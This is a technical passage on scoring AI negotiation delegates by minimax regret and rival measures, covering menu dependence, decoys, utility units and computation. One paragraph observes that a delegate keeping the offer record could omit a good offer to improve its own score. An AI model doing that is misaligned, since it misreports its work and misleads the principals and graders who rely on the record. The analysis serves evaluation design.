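Suppose the supplier would have accepted all five deals. An evaluator who wants to praise the delegate that signed P can list S and omit T, and one who prefers R can list T and omit S. Both lists contain only genuine deals, and both calculations are correct. A reader who sees only the scores cannot tell that the choice of list decided the winner, so an evaluator should fix the rule for building *A* before seeing which deals the delegates signed.

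This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The company that runs Britain's electricity network uses a minimax-regret analysis each year to help decide which reinforcement projects to start. Anderson and Zachary construct an example of such a decision with three projects, X, Y and Z, whose costs are additive. When all three are available, the rule selects only Y, with a worst regret of 2. If Z is not available, it selects both X and Y, with a worst regret of 1. Whether X goes ahead therefore depends on whether Z is available, even though the rule never selects Z. Anderson and Zachary point out that if different firms offer the projects, a firm has a reason to propose an option just to influence the result.

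A delegate has a simpler way to improve its score if it keeps the record of offers from which the grader builds *A*. Removing a deal from *A* can never raise the maximum regret of the deals that remain, so leaving a good offer out of the record may improve the delegate's score and cannot worsen it.

Anderson and Zachary show that minimax regret can produce a cycle when deals are compared two at a time. Suppose three contracts are scored on price, delivery and guarantee, and the principal has said nothing about the weights. Contract K scores (70, 40, 40), L scores (40, 60, 50) and M scores (50, 30, 70). If *A* contains only K and L, K wins with a maximum regret of 20 against 30. L beats M and M beats K with the same regrets. If *A* contains all three, each has a maximum regret of 30 and they tie. A tournament of pairwise comparisons is therefore a poor substitute for scoring every deal against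 one fixed *A*, which gives each deal a single number and so can't produce a cycle.

One possible defence against extreme options is to compare each deal with the median alternative instead of the best one. Anderson and Zachary find that their manipulation no longer works in general against this median regret. But median regret makes the score vulnerable to decoys again. With P, Q and R in *A*, the maximum median regret is 7 for P and 3 for Q. Adding the deal (75, 25), which P beats on both terms, changes the figures to 3.5 for P and 4 for Q, and P wins. I would rather defend a score against attractive deals than against bad ones, because an evaluator must at least find an attractive deal, while anybody can invent a bad one.

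### Why other regret scores have the same problem

Anderson and Zachary prove that if a regret-based rule is free of menu dependence, so that changes to a third option never affect the order of the other two, it is essentially equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities for the scenarios. Their result covers rules that choose the option with the lowest value of some function of its regrets in a finite number of scenarios. The function must be continuous and must never fall when a regret rises, and there must be at least three options.

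The proof works by changing the third option. Improving it in one scenario can raise the regrets of the other two options there by the same amount. If the ranking of those two must stay the same under every such change, a given increase in regret has to count the same whatever the starting level. This rules out maximum regret, which does not change until the regret in that scenario exceeds the current worst case. Only a weighted sum remains, and its weights can be rescaled into probabilities.

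We can see the difference by giving *w* = 0.3 and *w* = 0.7 a probability of one half each. Without S, the average regrets of P, Q and R are 10, 13 and 10. With S, they are 15.5, 18.5 and 15.5. Adding S raises all three by 5.5, so their order stays the same. However, average regret can only be calculated if someone supplies the probabilities.

Minimax regret implies probabilities in one sense, but they change with the available options. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, explain that a minimax rule is usually also the best rule on average under some "least favorable" probabilities, which depend on the available rules. Suppose our delegate may randomize its choice. With P, Q and R available, the least favorable probability of *w* = 0.3 is one half. Adding S raises it to about 0.6, even though nothing about the principal has made the lower weight more likely.

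Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats failures of independence of irrelevant alternatives as the observable sign that a person perceives ambiguity. This fits delegation well, because the order of two deals can depend on a third only when the functions in *U* disagree about which of the two is better. If *U* contains a single function, a new deal raises every score by the same amount and so cannot change the order of the existing deals. If P is at least as good as Q under every function in *U*, P scores at least as well as Q for any *A*.

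If two deals swap places when the list changes, a good response is to ask the principal another question, such as whether price matters at least as much as delivery. If it does, the scores of P and Q are 0 and 13 without S, and 11 and 24 with it. If delivery matters at least as much as price, they are 20 and 13 either way. Under each answer, P and Q stay in the same order with or without S, although some other deal might still reverse that order if the answer is delivery.

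Another option is to drop regret and score each deal by its lowest utility under any function in *U*. That gives 45 for P, 52 for Q and 45 for R, and no addition to *A* can change these scores. But Halpern and Leung's comparison of decision rules shows that we would lose independence, an axiom that the worst-case utility rule violates. It says that mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, should not change their order.

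Suppose a coin toss, independent of the delegate's choice, will decide whether the signed deal stands or the supplier replaces it with R. P then has an expected utility of 55 at both ends of the range, while Q has 58.5 at one end and 48.5 at the other, so worst-case utility now favors P instead of Q. Q still has the lower maximum regret, 6.5 against P's 10, because the coin toss affects every alternative in the same way and halves all the losses.

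### A limit on the error

A grader will rarely have the complete list of available deals, so we need to know how wrong the scores can be. We derive the bound below from the definitions rather than taking it from the literature.

Let *A*′ be the grader's list and *A* the full set that contains it. Let *h* be the largest rise in the best attainable utility, over all functions in *U*, when we move from *A*′ to *A*:

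*h* = max over *u* in *U* of [*V*(*u*, *A*) − *V*(*u*, *A*′)]

For every *u*, the best attainable utility rises by at least 0 and at most *h*. The loss from a signed deal *x* under *u* is that utility minus *u*(*x*), and *u*(*x*) doesn't change. Every loss therefore rises by between 0 and *h*, and so does the largest one:

*MR* with *A*′ ≤ *MR* with *A* ≤ *MR* with *A*′ + *h*

If *x* scores better than *y* by more than *h* on the shorter list, it also scores better on the longer list, because at worst the score of *x* rises by *h* and the score of *y* stays the same.

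In the example, S raises the best attainable utility by at most 11, at *w* = 0.7, so *h* = 11. P and Q could swap because the gap between them was only 7. P's score stayed the same and Q's rose by the full 11, so no smaller bound would be correct for every case.

Calculating *h* exactly requires the complete list, but an upper limit may be enough. Suppose we know that the price and delivery scores of any deal the supplier would accept add up to at most 120, with neither above 100. The best conceivable deal is then worth 76 at either end of the range, compared with 65 on the current list, so *h* is at most 11. We can report a range of 13 to 24 for Q and 20 to 31 for P and R. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell which deal deserves the better grade. If we knew only that no score exceeds 100, the ranges would be too wide to be much use, because *h* could be as high as 45. A deal worth 100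 might exist at *w* = 0.5, where the best deal on the list is worth 55.

A random sample of alternatives therefore understates regret, because it can miss the deal that makes the signed one look worst but can't add one that makes it look even worse. The error shrinks as the sample grows, so scores from samples of different sizes are hard to compare. The next table takes P, Q, R and S as the full set and gives the average score over all possible samples drawn from the three unsigned deals.

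| Alternatives in the sample | Average score if P was signed | Average score if Q was signed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 12.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 of 3 | 17.0 | 20.3 |
| All 3 | 20.0 | 24.0 |

P is ahead in every row. But if one evaluator grades P against two alternatives and another grades Q against one, Q looks slightly better, with an average of 16.7 to P's 17.0. The same thing happens when evaluators repeat a negotiation and use the results as alternatives. In Anthropic's market, the seller who got $38 for a folding bike appeared to have lost $27, because another run produced $65. If a further run had produced $70, that loss would have grown to $32 and the $65 sale would have shown a loss of $5, though neither sale had changed.

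Using the same sample for every delegate removes the unfairness of unequal sample sizes, but it doesn't guarantee the right order, since one score may be too low by *h* while another is exact. With additive utilities, it is better to search directly for the best deal at each corner of *U*. For a given *U*, those few deals determine the maximum regret of every signed deal, and a random sample can easily miss them.

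### Should a grade depend on what was available?

Someone could reply that menu dependence is not a defect, because regret should depend on what was available. A principal who values price at *w* = 0.7 and gets Q has lost 13 if P was the best alternative and 24 if S was. The true loss therefore also depends on *A*, and few would call it a bad measure for that reason. A score that ignored S when it was available would miss nearly half of this principal's loss.

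I think this justifies the change in Q's score if the supplier would have signed S. It is less convincing as a defence of the new order of P and Q, because the difference in utility between them is the same as before for every *w*. If the principal's actual weight on price is 0.4, R is the best deal whether or not S is available, and the true losses are 10 for P and 8 for Q. Adding S still makes the grader rank P above Q, although its availability is no evidence of what the principal wants. The order of two maximum regrets shows which deal has the lower limit on its loss, and a grader shouldn't present it as showing which deal the principal would prefer.

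The defence fails completely if S was never available, because including it in *A* then raises Q's score to 24 for no good reason. That score is still a valid upper limit on the principal's loss, since extra deals can only loosen the limit. Leaving out a deal that was available is more serious. If S was on offer and the grader missed it, Q's score is 13, but a principal with *w* = 0.7 has lost 24. Both errors can produce an unfair ranking, but only an omission can make the score lower than the actual loss. Deciding which deals a counterparty would really have accepted is a large, separate problem.

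Menu dependence also prevents a low score from carrying over from one negotiation to the next. P scored 0 against Q and R once we knew that *w* was at least 0.5. If the supplier offers S next month, a delegate that signs P again scores 11, even though our knowledge of the principal hasn't changed. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* gives this as a reason not to rely on regret over a fixed set. The policies available for allocating hearts change with the patients, the supply of donors and clinical practice, so the paper's method is designed to learn the weights themselves.

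The same work defines regret in a way that does carry over to new sets of options. It replaces the list of real options with every possible profile of non-negative outcome scores whose squares sum to 1, and scales the weights in the same way. The best profile for any set of weights is then the one that matches them exactly, and the maximum regret of a guess is half the squared distance to the furthest weights that remain possible. If that regret is at most 0.00125, the guess is within 0.05 of the true weights and gives the utility of any such profile to within 0.05. Choosing the profile with the highest estimated utility from any list, old or new, therefore loses at most 0.1.

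This takes many more questions than grading a single deal. The 26 people in the heart-transplant study answered an average of about 40 comparisons each, and those who gave up had answered about eight. The guarantee also assumes their answers fit a weighted sum. When the researchers asked each person ten more questions, the learned weights predicted 76% of the answers.

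## Units of utility and rival ways to score the same deal

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, including preferences between lotteries, but it multiplies losses by the same number, because losses are differences in utility. For example, if the consistent set *U* contains only two functions, with price weights *w* of 0.3 and 0.7, doubling every utility under the *w* = 0.7 function doubles the losses under that function and leaves the losses under the other unchanged.

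| Signed deal | Loss at *w* = 0.3 | Loss at *w* = 0.7, doubled | Maximum regret | Maximum regret before doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Q | 13 | 26 | 26 | 13 |
| R | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

P now has a better score than Q, although the deals and the principal's possible preferences are the same as before. Doubling both functions would have kept the original ranking, since every score would have doubled. Adding a constant to one function doesn't change the ranking either, because it raises the utility of the best deal and the signed deal equally. Only changing the scale of one function relative to the other can reorder the deals.

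The principal cannot tell us what that relative size should be, because at most one of the two functions describes the principal, and someone with *w* = 0.7 makes the same choices whether we write the utility of P as 65 or 130. The grader therefore has to set the relative size by convention.

Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, similarly show that when the state of the world is uncertain, the usual axioms single out minimax regret if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If every payoff in a boom is higher than every payoff in a recession, someone could ignore one of the states and still satisfy the axioms. This is because one axiom requires that relabelling the states make no difference, and it rules nothing out when no payoff can occur in both states. So even a rule that uses only differences within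 each state needs some way to compare payoffs across states.

### Choosing a unit

Our example uses the convention that the two weights add up to 1, so the deal (100, 100) is worth 100 and the deal (0, 0) is worth 0 under every function in *U*. Other conventions give different scores, and some change which deal has the lowest score. In the table, *U* still contains only the two functions.

| Unit of loss | P | Q | R | Lowest score |
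|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, with weights that add up to 1 | 20 | 13 | 20 | Q |
| Points of price score | 66.7 | 43.3 | 28.6 | R |
| Points of delivery score | 28.6 | 43.3 | 66.7 | P |
| Share of the gap between a fallback (50, 10) and the ideal deal | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.32 | Q |
| Share of the best utility in *A* | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.31 | Q |
| Share of the range from the worst to the best deal in *A* | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | Q |

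Suppose each point of price score is worth $10, so that we can measure losses in dollars. R costs $500 more than P. A principal with *w* = 0.3 would pay up to $1,167 for R's faster delivery, so signing P loses that principal $667. The faster delivery is worth only $214 to a principal with *w* = 0.7, who loses $286 if the delegate signs R. R therefore has the lowest maximum regret in dollars. Principals who care little about price would pay a lot for speed, so their losses look large in dollars. If we measure in delivery points instead, the losses of principals who care little about delivery look large, and P has the lowest maximum regret.

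A loss in dollars is easy to understand, because it is the payment that would make up for the worse deal. It also suits procurement clients who worry about paying more than they had to. But converting utility to dollars assumes that a dollar matters equally to the principal at every price, which is doubtful when a deal takes up most of a budget. And when people swap books, there may be no price to convert into.

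Fixed anchor deals are a more general solution. The grader picks two deals and gives them utilities of 0 and 1 under every function. In the table, the lower anchor is an existing offer from another supplier, with a price score of 50 and a delivery score of 10, and the upper anchor is the ideal deal. The gap between them is 78 points at *w* = 0.3 and 62 at *w* = 0.7, so the same loss of 20 points is a larger share of the gap at *w* = 0.7, which breaks the tie between P and R. The upper anchor has to score well above the lower one under every function in *U*, because even a trivial loss would be a large share of a small gap.

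Dividing each loss by the best utility in *A* also cancels the effect of doubling a utility function. At *w* = 0.3, P loses 20 of a possible 65, a share of about 0.31. But the share depends on where we put the zero. If we add 100 to every utility, P's loss is still 20 but the best utility is 165, so the share falls to 0.12. This method therefore needs a meaningful zero, such as the principal's position without any deal.

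Dividing by the range from the worst to the best deal in *A* avoids having to choose a zero point, but it makes the score depend on bad deals. With P, Q and R available, the range is 20 at either weight, and the scores are 1, 0.65 and 1. If we add a worthless deal, (0, 0), the range grows to 65 and the scores fall to about 0.31, 0.20 and 0.31. The delegate's result looks much better only because the supplier would also have accepted that deal.

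Adding a bad deal can change the order too. Suppose we add (0, 60) instead, which is worse than R on both terms. It is worth 42 at *w* = 0.3 and 18 at *w* = 0.7, so the two ranges become 23 and 47. P then scores 0.87, Q 0.57 and R 0.43. An evaluator who prefers P can add (60, 0), which reverses the scores of P and R. Rescaling maximum regret this way makes it vulnerable to such decoys, which do not affect ordinary maximum regret.

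The method can also exaggerate small losses. If *U* contains every *w* from 0.3 to 0.7, Q is the worst of the three deals at *w* = 0.5, where it loses 3 points out of a range of 3. Q then scores 1, as do P and R, so the grader can no longer tell the deals apart.

Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, suggest that groups divide each member's loss by the gap between that member's best and worst alternatives, then choose the alternative for which the largest relative loss is smallest. This has some appeal when the members have no common unit of utility, but someone could influence the result by adding bad alternatives to the list.

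For grading delegates, fixed anchors or money seem best, because changes to *A* cannot alter the unit. The grader should choose the unit before seeing which deals the delegates signed, and report it with the score. Recalculating with a second unit is a useful check. Here it shows that the order of P, Q and R depends on the choice of unit, so a claim that one delegate beat another would be weak. Some results hold in any unit. A score of 0 stays 0, and a deal that loses no more than another under every function in *U* cannot have a higher maximum regret.

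### When the principal has only ranked the deals

Suppose we know how a principal ranks three deals but not how much better each is than the next. We can give the first a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. The second could be anywhere in between, so signing it instead of the first could lose almost 1. The second and third deals therefore both have a maximum regret of 1, even though we know the principal prefers the second.

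This is why Boutilier and colleagues insist that judging a non-optimal decision requires some quantitative information. They add that a ranking alone does not show whether further questions are worthwhile, since the answers could improve the decision slightly or enormously.

One question about a lottery is enough to separate the two deals. If the principal prefers the second deal to a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the third, the second is worth at least 0.6. Its maximum regret falls to 0.4, while that of the third stays at 1. A rougher answer also helps, because if the improvement from the third deal to the second is at least as large as that from the second to the first, the second is worth at least 0.5. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin develop decision rules for cases where some of the information about preferences is only a ranking and some also shows their strength.

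Rankings are more informative when the grader already has scores for the separate terms. If our principal says only that P is better than Q, then 30 + 50*w* must be at least 52, so *w* must be at least 0.44, and P's maximum regret falls from 20 to 6. The principal's answer contains no numbers, but the grader can use the additive formula and the scores for price and delivery to turn it into a limit on *w*. If the grader chose those scores badly, the maximum regret of 6 will be wrong too.

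### The case for averaging

The main objection to maximum regret is that it is too cautious. A single utility function determines the score, however unlikely that function is, so perhaps an evaluator should average the losses over *U* instead. If every *w* from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely, the best deal is worth 60 on average, P and R are each worth 55, and Q is worth 52. The average losses are therefore 5 for P and R and 8 for Q. This reverses the order by maximum regret, where Q scores 13 and the others score 20.

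Average loss has a clear advantage when the set of alternatives is uncertain. If *V*(*u*, *A*) is again the utility of the best deal in *A* under *u*, then

average loss of *x* = average of *V*(*u*, *A*) − average of *u*(*x*)

Only the first term depends on *A*, and it is the same for every signed deal, so adding a deal such as S cannot change the order of the others. Ranking deals by average loss is therefore equivalent to ranking them by average utility, which Halpern and Leung describe as well known.

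Averaging does not solve the problem of units, however. If *w* is either 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, the average losses are 10, 13 and 10. Doubling the utilities at *w* = 0.7 makes them 10, 19.5 and 20. Keeping the old utilities but making *w* = 0.7 twice as likely as *w* = 0.3 gives the same order. So a grader who averages has to defend the units and the probabilities together.

The average loss also depends on which possibilities we treat as equally likely. We assumed that every value of *w* is equally likely, but we could just as well assume that every ratio of the price weight to the delivery weight is equally likely, from 3:7 to 7:3. High values of *w* then become more probable, and the average losses change to 2.7 for P, 8.4 for Q and 8.2 for R. R no longer ties with P and is barely ahead of Q, though we have learned nothing new about the principal.

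Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, points out that statisticians who cannot justify a particular set of starting probabilities sometimes fall back on a default, but they disagree about what the default should be, and the choice affects the decision. Salo and Hämäläinen add that getting a full probability distribution from a decision maker would take a major effort. A principal who spent five minutes briefing a delegate is unlikely to make that effort.

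Some evidence favours rules based on the middle of *U*. In simulations that Salo and Hämäläinen cite, choosing by central values tended to give a lower expected loss than other rules. For our three deals, a grader who used the midpoint *w* = 0.5 would favour P and R over Q. But as Salo and Hämäläinen point out, the design of the simulations may have helped such rules. The ends of each range came from multiplying and dividing a true ratio between two weights by the same factor, so the truth was always near the middle. Real principals' preferences may lie close to one end of what their words allow.

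### Is caution a fault in a grade?

Boutilier and colleagues reply that probabilities are hard to justify and that their procurement clients wanted guarantees. They call a decision that is nearly optimal on average "cold comfort" to a user for whom it turns out badly. They also think the worry about pessimism is mostly unfounded, because a few well-chosen questions can make the maximum regret very low.

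The argument about questions was made for a way to choose, and it is weaker when applied to grading. A grader can still question the principal after the delegate has signed, and the answers may show that the deal was fine. But if they show that it was bad, it is too late to pick another.

Whether their point about probabilities holds depends on who is scoring the deal. Someone who assesses one contract for one principal usually has no good basis for a distribution. A company that has negotiated for thousands of customers may know how often each kind of preference occurs, and it would be wasteful to ignore those records. Still, the frequencies describe the customers as a group, and an unusual customer can lose much more than the average one. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, develop both a probabilistic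 and a regret-based method, and recommend the regret-based one when information about the distribution is not easily available.

The argument about guarantees is stronger when maximum regret is used to grade deals than when it is used to choose them. A delegate that follows the minimax regret rule signs Q and gives up at least 3 points to limit the loss to 13. A grader can report that P could have lost the principal up to 20 points without making anybody give up 3. But delegates will learn to sign deals like Q if developers train them to get low scores or principals use the scores to choose delegates.

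A low maximum regret should also satisfy someone who would rather use an average, since the expected loss cannot exceed the maximum regret. The two scores can differ widely only when the maximum regret is high. For P, the maximum regret is 20, and the average loss is 5 if all values of *w* are equally likely. Reporting both figures would be more informative than reporting either alone, as long as the grader states the probabilities behind the average.

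Salo and Hämäläinen also distinguish calculating maximum regret from using it to choose. They call it the "maximum loss of value" and had used it earlier in *Preference Ratios in Multiattribute Evaluation (PRIME)* (2001). In the 2004 paper, they show that adding an alternative can reverse the measure's ranking of two others, and advise anyone who finds this unacceptable not to choose by it. They would still calculate it, because it shows how much value is at stake and so whether asking more questions is worthwhile.

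Their advice gives more support to reporting maximum regret as an amount the principal may have lost than to ranking delegates by it, since a ranking can reverse in the same way. Manski is less worried about such reversals. He argues that they matter only for their effect on welfare, and that they need not lead anyone to choose an option that is worse than another in some state and no better in any. That answers an objection to using minimax regret to choose, but it may still be unfair to rank a delegate lower because someone lengthened the list.

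Salo and Hämäläinen suggest central values for modest decisions that come up often, and more cautious rules when the stakes and uncertainty are high. If a delegate buys office supplies every day, its losses and gains relative to other delegates will roughly even out, so average loss is a sensible measure. A company that signs one ten-year supply contract has no later deals to offset a bad one, so it has more reason to consider the worst case.

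### Other scores

Graders can also score a deal by its worst-case utility, its probability of being the best deal, or a weighted form of regret. In the next table, lower is better for the three kinds of loss, and higher is better for the other two scores. The probabilities assume that every *w* from 0.3 to 0.7 is equally likely. The weights in weighted regret rise evenly from 0.5 at *w* = 0.3 to 1 at *w* = 0.7.

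| Score | P | Q | R | What the grader needs besides *U* | Can a third deal reorder two others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret | 20 | 13 | 20 | *A* and a common unit | Yes |
| Average loss | 5 | 8 | 5 | *A*, a common unit and probabilities | No |
| Worst-case utility | 45 | 52 | 45 | A common unit and a common zero | No |
| Probability of being best | ½ | 0 | ½ | *A* and probabilities | Yes |
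| Weighted regret | 10 | 13 | 20 | *A*, a common unit and plausibility weights | Yes |

**Worst-case utility** is the least that a deal can be worth under any function in *U*. It does not require a list of alternatives, so it is useful when nobody knows what the other side would have accepted. But without that list, the grader cannot detect a missed opportunity. If the supplier would have signed (90, 90), Q's worst-case utility is still 52, but its maximum regret rises from 13 to 38. Worst-case utility rewards a delegate for stopping at tolerable terms, however much more it could have got. It also gives a delegate credit for working in an easy market.

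Worst-case utility depends on where each function has its zero, but regret does not. If we add 50 to every utility at *w* = 0.7, the worst-case utilities become 45, 52 and 65, and R moves into first place. Puppe and Schlag discuss the underlying problem. If all payoffs in a recession are lower than all payoffs in a boom, a firm that looks only at its lowest payoff will ignore the boom. Similarly, if one function in *U* gives every deal a lower utility than the other functions do, it alone determines the worst-case utilities.

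**The probability of being best** is the chance that the signed deal is the best one in *A*. It needs no common unit, because we only have to rank the deals under each function. As Salo and Hämäläinen describe it, the original version of stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis (SMAA) recommends the alternative that is best for the largest share of the possible weights. They call this a rather optimistic way to deal with incomplete information, since it rules out alternatives that do fairly well everywhere but are never the best.

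A delegate that expects this grade should choose one set of preferences and aim for the deal that is exactly best under it. It gets no credit for a compromise like Q, and it can lose all its credit over a trivial difference. If the supplier would also have signed (81, 30), P is no longer best for any *w*, and its probability of being best falls from one half to 0, even though the new deal is better than P by at most 0.7 points.

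Salo and Hämäläinen give an example in which adding an option reverses the order of two others. One alternative scores (0.7, 0), another scores (0, 0.6), and nothing is known about the weights. The first is best for 54% of the possible weights and the second for 46%. They then add a third alternative that scores (0.6, 0.225), which is now best for much of the range where the first had been. The first's share falls to 31% and the second's only to 38%, so the second now ranks above the first.

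**Weighted regret** is an intermediate method that Halpern and Leung developed for uncertainty about the world. They give each candidate probability distribution a weight from 0 to 1, with 1 for the most plausible. To score an option, they multiply its expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight and take the largest product. We can weight utility functions the same way. If *w* = 0.3 has a weight of 0.5, P's loss of 20 there counts as 10. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary maximum regret, so weighted regret is menu-dependent too.

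The weights can come from evidence. Halpern and Leung return to the robot that may have broken one cupcake or ten. A passer-by reports that the first 100 of the 1,000 cupcakes are intact. The probability of finding those 100 intact is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Dividing both by the larger gives weights of 1 and about 0.39. The weighting reduces the regret from carrying on when ten are broken from 10,000 to about 3,900. Checking the cupcakes still has a weighted regret of 4,999, so carrying on becomes the better choice.

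A grader could treat a principal's past orders in the same way. If a principal with *w* = 0.7 would have placed those orders with probability 0.8, and one with *w* = 0.3 with probability 0.4, the weights are 1 and 0.5, and P has the lowest weighted regret. This rewards a delegate for using evidence about the principal without letting it ignore less likely preferences. The method assumes the preferences have not changed, just as Halpern and Leung assume that a stable process produces the observations.

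Weighted regret gives a weaker guarantee. P has a weighted regret of 10, but a principal with *w* = 0.3 who gets P loses 20. To get a limit on the loss under a particular function, we have to divide the score by that function's weight, which here gives 10 / 0.5 = 20. As the weight approaches 0, the limit becomes too large to be useful.

Weights also make the problem of units easier to see. When we doubled the utilities at *w* = 0.7, the scores of P, Q and R became 20, 26 and 40, twice the weighted regrets of 10, 13 and 20. A grader who carelessly doubles the utilities of one function therefore ranks the deals the same way as one who has decided that the other function is half as plausible.

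Because these scores can favour different deals, the choice of score can decide who wins. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that group members may argue for whichever decision rule favours their preferred alternative, and recommend agreeing on the rule in advance. The same precaution makes sense when a developer tests its own delegate against a competitor's.

### Grading a way of negotiating

Economists already use maximum regret to evaluate decision procedures that people adopted for other reasons. Manski describes a comparison of two ways to choose between medical treatments after a trial with 145 patients in each group. One rule picks the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial. The other switches to the new treatment only if it passes a conventional statistical test, which keeps the chance of a mistaken switch at about 5%.

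For each possible pair of true success rates, a rule's regret is the probability that it picks the worse treatment, multiplied by the difference between the two rates. Over a grid of possible rates, the maximum regret is 0.01 for the simple rule and 0.05 for the test. The test does worse because it guards heavily against one kind of mistake and ignores the size of the loss from each mistake. Its users didn't choose it to minimise regret, but the comparison shows how far from optimal it can be.

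Manski prefers maximum regret to worst-case welfare partly because a rule based on worst-case welfare often ignores the trial results. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, propose a similar evaluation for machine-learning systems. They object that developers usually test one trained system on one set of data, and they would instead evaluate the training method across all the samples it might have learned from and all the populations it might be applied to. A method with low maximum regret is close to optimal in all these cases.

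Maximum regret depends heavily on which cases the evaluator considers possible. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), Dominitz and Manski examine rules that treat patients whose predicted risk of illness is above some threshold. One American guideline, for example, recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. They simulate rules that use flawed prediction models or unsuitable thresholds. When any pattern of risk is possible, some of these rules have a maximum regret far above zero. When risk never falls as the patient characteristic in the model increases, many flawed models give a maximum regret close to zero, provided the threshold is well chosen. Similarly, an evaluator of delegates can raise or lower their maximum regret by choosing which utility functions belong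 to *U*.

These studies score a procedure before its data are known, whereas maximum regret is a score for one signed deal. The difference matters for delegates that usually do well but sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a delegate asks whether price matters at least as much as delivery, then signs P or R based on the answer it hears. It mishears one answer in ten, and a wrong choice between P and R loses at most 20, so its expected loss is at most 2 for any *w* from 0.3 to 0.7. A delegate that always signs Q has a maximum regret of 13.

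With enough repeated negotiations, a tester could estimate the average loss separately for each kind of principal and report the highest of those averages. This method uses probabilities for the delegate's mistakes, because the tester can observe how often they happen, but not for preferences, whose frequency may be unknown. However, a principal with *w* = 0.3 who ends up with P because the delegate misheard their answer still loses 20.

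## Computing the score, from short lists to large contracts

Maximum regret is easy to compute when the alternatives fit on a short list and the principal's utility is a weighted sum. In the supply contract example, the delegate signed a contract with scores of (0.9, 0.4, 0.5) for price, delivery and guarantee. The signed contract's regret against the faster contract, (0.5, 0.8, 0.5), was 0.04. Suppose the supplier would also have signed (0.7, 0.5, 1) and (0.6, 0.7, 0.9), which cost more but have better guarantees.

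Under weights *p*, *d* and *g*, the contract (0.6, 0.7, 0.9) beats the signed one by −0.3*p* + 0.3*d* + 0.4*g*. To find the pairwise regret, the grader makes this difference as large as the principal's statements allow:

maximise −0.3*p* + 0.3*d* + 0.4*g*, subject to

- *p* + *d* + *g* = 1, with no weight below 0
- *g* ≤ 0.2
- −0.1 ≤ *p* − *d* ≤ 0.1
- *p* ≥ 0.45
- 0.2*p* − 0.1*d* − 0.4*g* ≥ 0

This is a linear program, a problem in which the quantity to maximise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns. Standard software solves one this small almost instantly. The maximum is about 0.042, at weights of roughly (0.45, 0.43, 0.12). The grader solves one such program for each alternative and keeps the largest result. A new statement from the principal adds a constraint to every program, and a new alternative requires another program.

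### Checking the corners instead

The consistent set *U* in this example has only four corners, so we can get the same answer by hand. The table shows how much each alternative gains over the signed contract at each corner.

| Alternative | (0.55, 0.45, 0) | (0.45, 0.55, 0) | (0.45, 0.43, 0.12) | (0.48, 0.38, 0.14) | Pairwise regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.8, 0.5) | −0.040 | 0.040 | −0.007 | −0.040 | 0.040 |
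| (0.7, 0.5, 1) | −0.065 | −0.035 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| (0.6, 0.7, 0.9) | −0.030 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.028 | 0.042 |

Checking the corners is enough because the difference is linear in the weights, which is also why checking the two ends of the range was enough for P, Q and R. From any point inside *U*, we can move in some direction without lowering the difference until we reach an edge, and then along the edge to a corner. Each alternative here has its own worst corner, so checking a single "most pessimistic" set of weights would not have been safe.

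If a utility function has 20 unknown numbers and each can vary independently within its own range, *U* has 2²⁰ corners, or about a million. With 435 unknown numbers, it has more than 10¹³⁰. A linear program does not need a list of corners, because the solver moves towards better solutions and usually examines only a tiny fraction of the corners. Solving one program per alternative therefore suits a short list with many unknown weights. When there are few corners and many deals, finding the best deal at each corner works better.

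The program requires utility to be linear in the unknown weights, but not in the terms of the deal. Benabbou and colleagues use this to handle principals who dislike lopsided deals. They sort each deal's scores from worst to best and attach the weights to the ranks. Suppose the worse score gets a weight between 0.5 and 1 and the better score gets the rest. Deal P, with scores of 80 and 30, is then worth between 30 and 55, while Q is always worth 52, so the maximum regret is 22 for P and 3 for Q. A more flexible model, the Choquet integral, gives a weight to every combination of terms. Ten terms then require 1,024 weights, or 55 in a simpler version that considers only single terms and pairs.

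A catalogue of a few hundred items is still a short list. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, used a database of 186 apartments. Computing one apartment's maximum regret takes 185 pairwise comparisons. Finding the apartment with the lowest maximum regret could require comparing all 34,410 ordered pairs, but they avoided most of these by first comparing candidates with a small set of strong rivals. The calculation took about a second.

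### When the contracts can't be listed

A contract with 20 clauses and four options for each has about a trillion versions, too many to solve a linear program for each one. The grader also needs a utility function that has a manageable number of unknowns but still lets the value of one clause depend on another.

Generalized additive utility meets both needs. It adds up factors, each of which scores a small group of clauses together:

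*u*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*[1]) + *f*₂(*x*[2]) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*[*k*])

Here *x*[1] is the part of the contract that the first factor covers, and so on. The builder for whom early bricks are useless without early cement would have one factor covering both delivery dates. The form reduces to ordinary additive utility if every factor covers a single clause, and it can represent any preferences if one factor covers every clause. It is accurate for a particular choice of groups if the principal is indifferent between two lotteries whenever each combination of terms within a group is equally likely in both.

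Boutilier and colleagues describe house purchases this way, with 20 attributes such as floor area, age and garage. Some factors cover two or three attributes, because a pool requires a large yard and a fence, and a nearby park makes up for a small yard. The 29 factors have 160 entries in total, so the grader needs 320 upper and lower bounds, compared with nearly 100 million without the factors.

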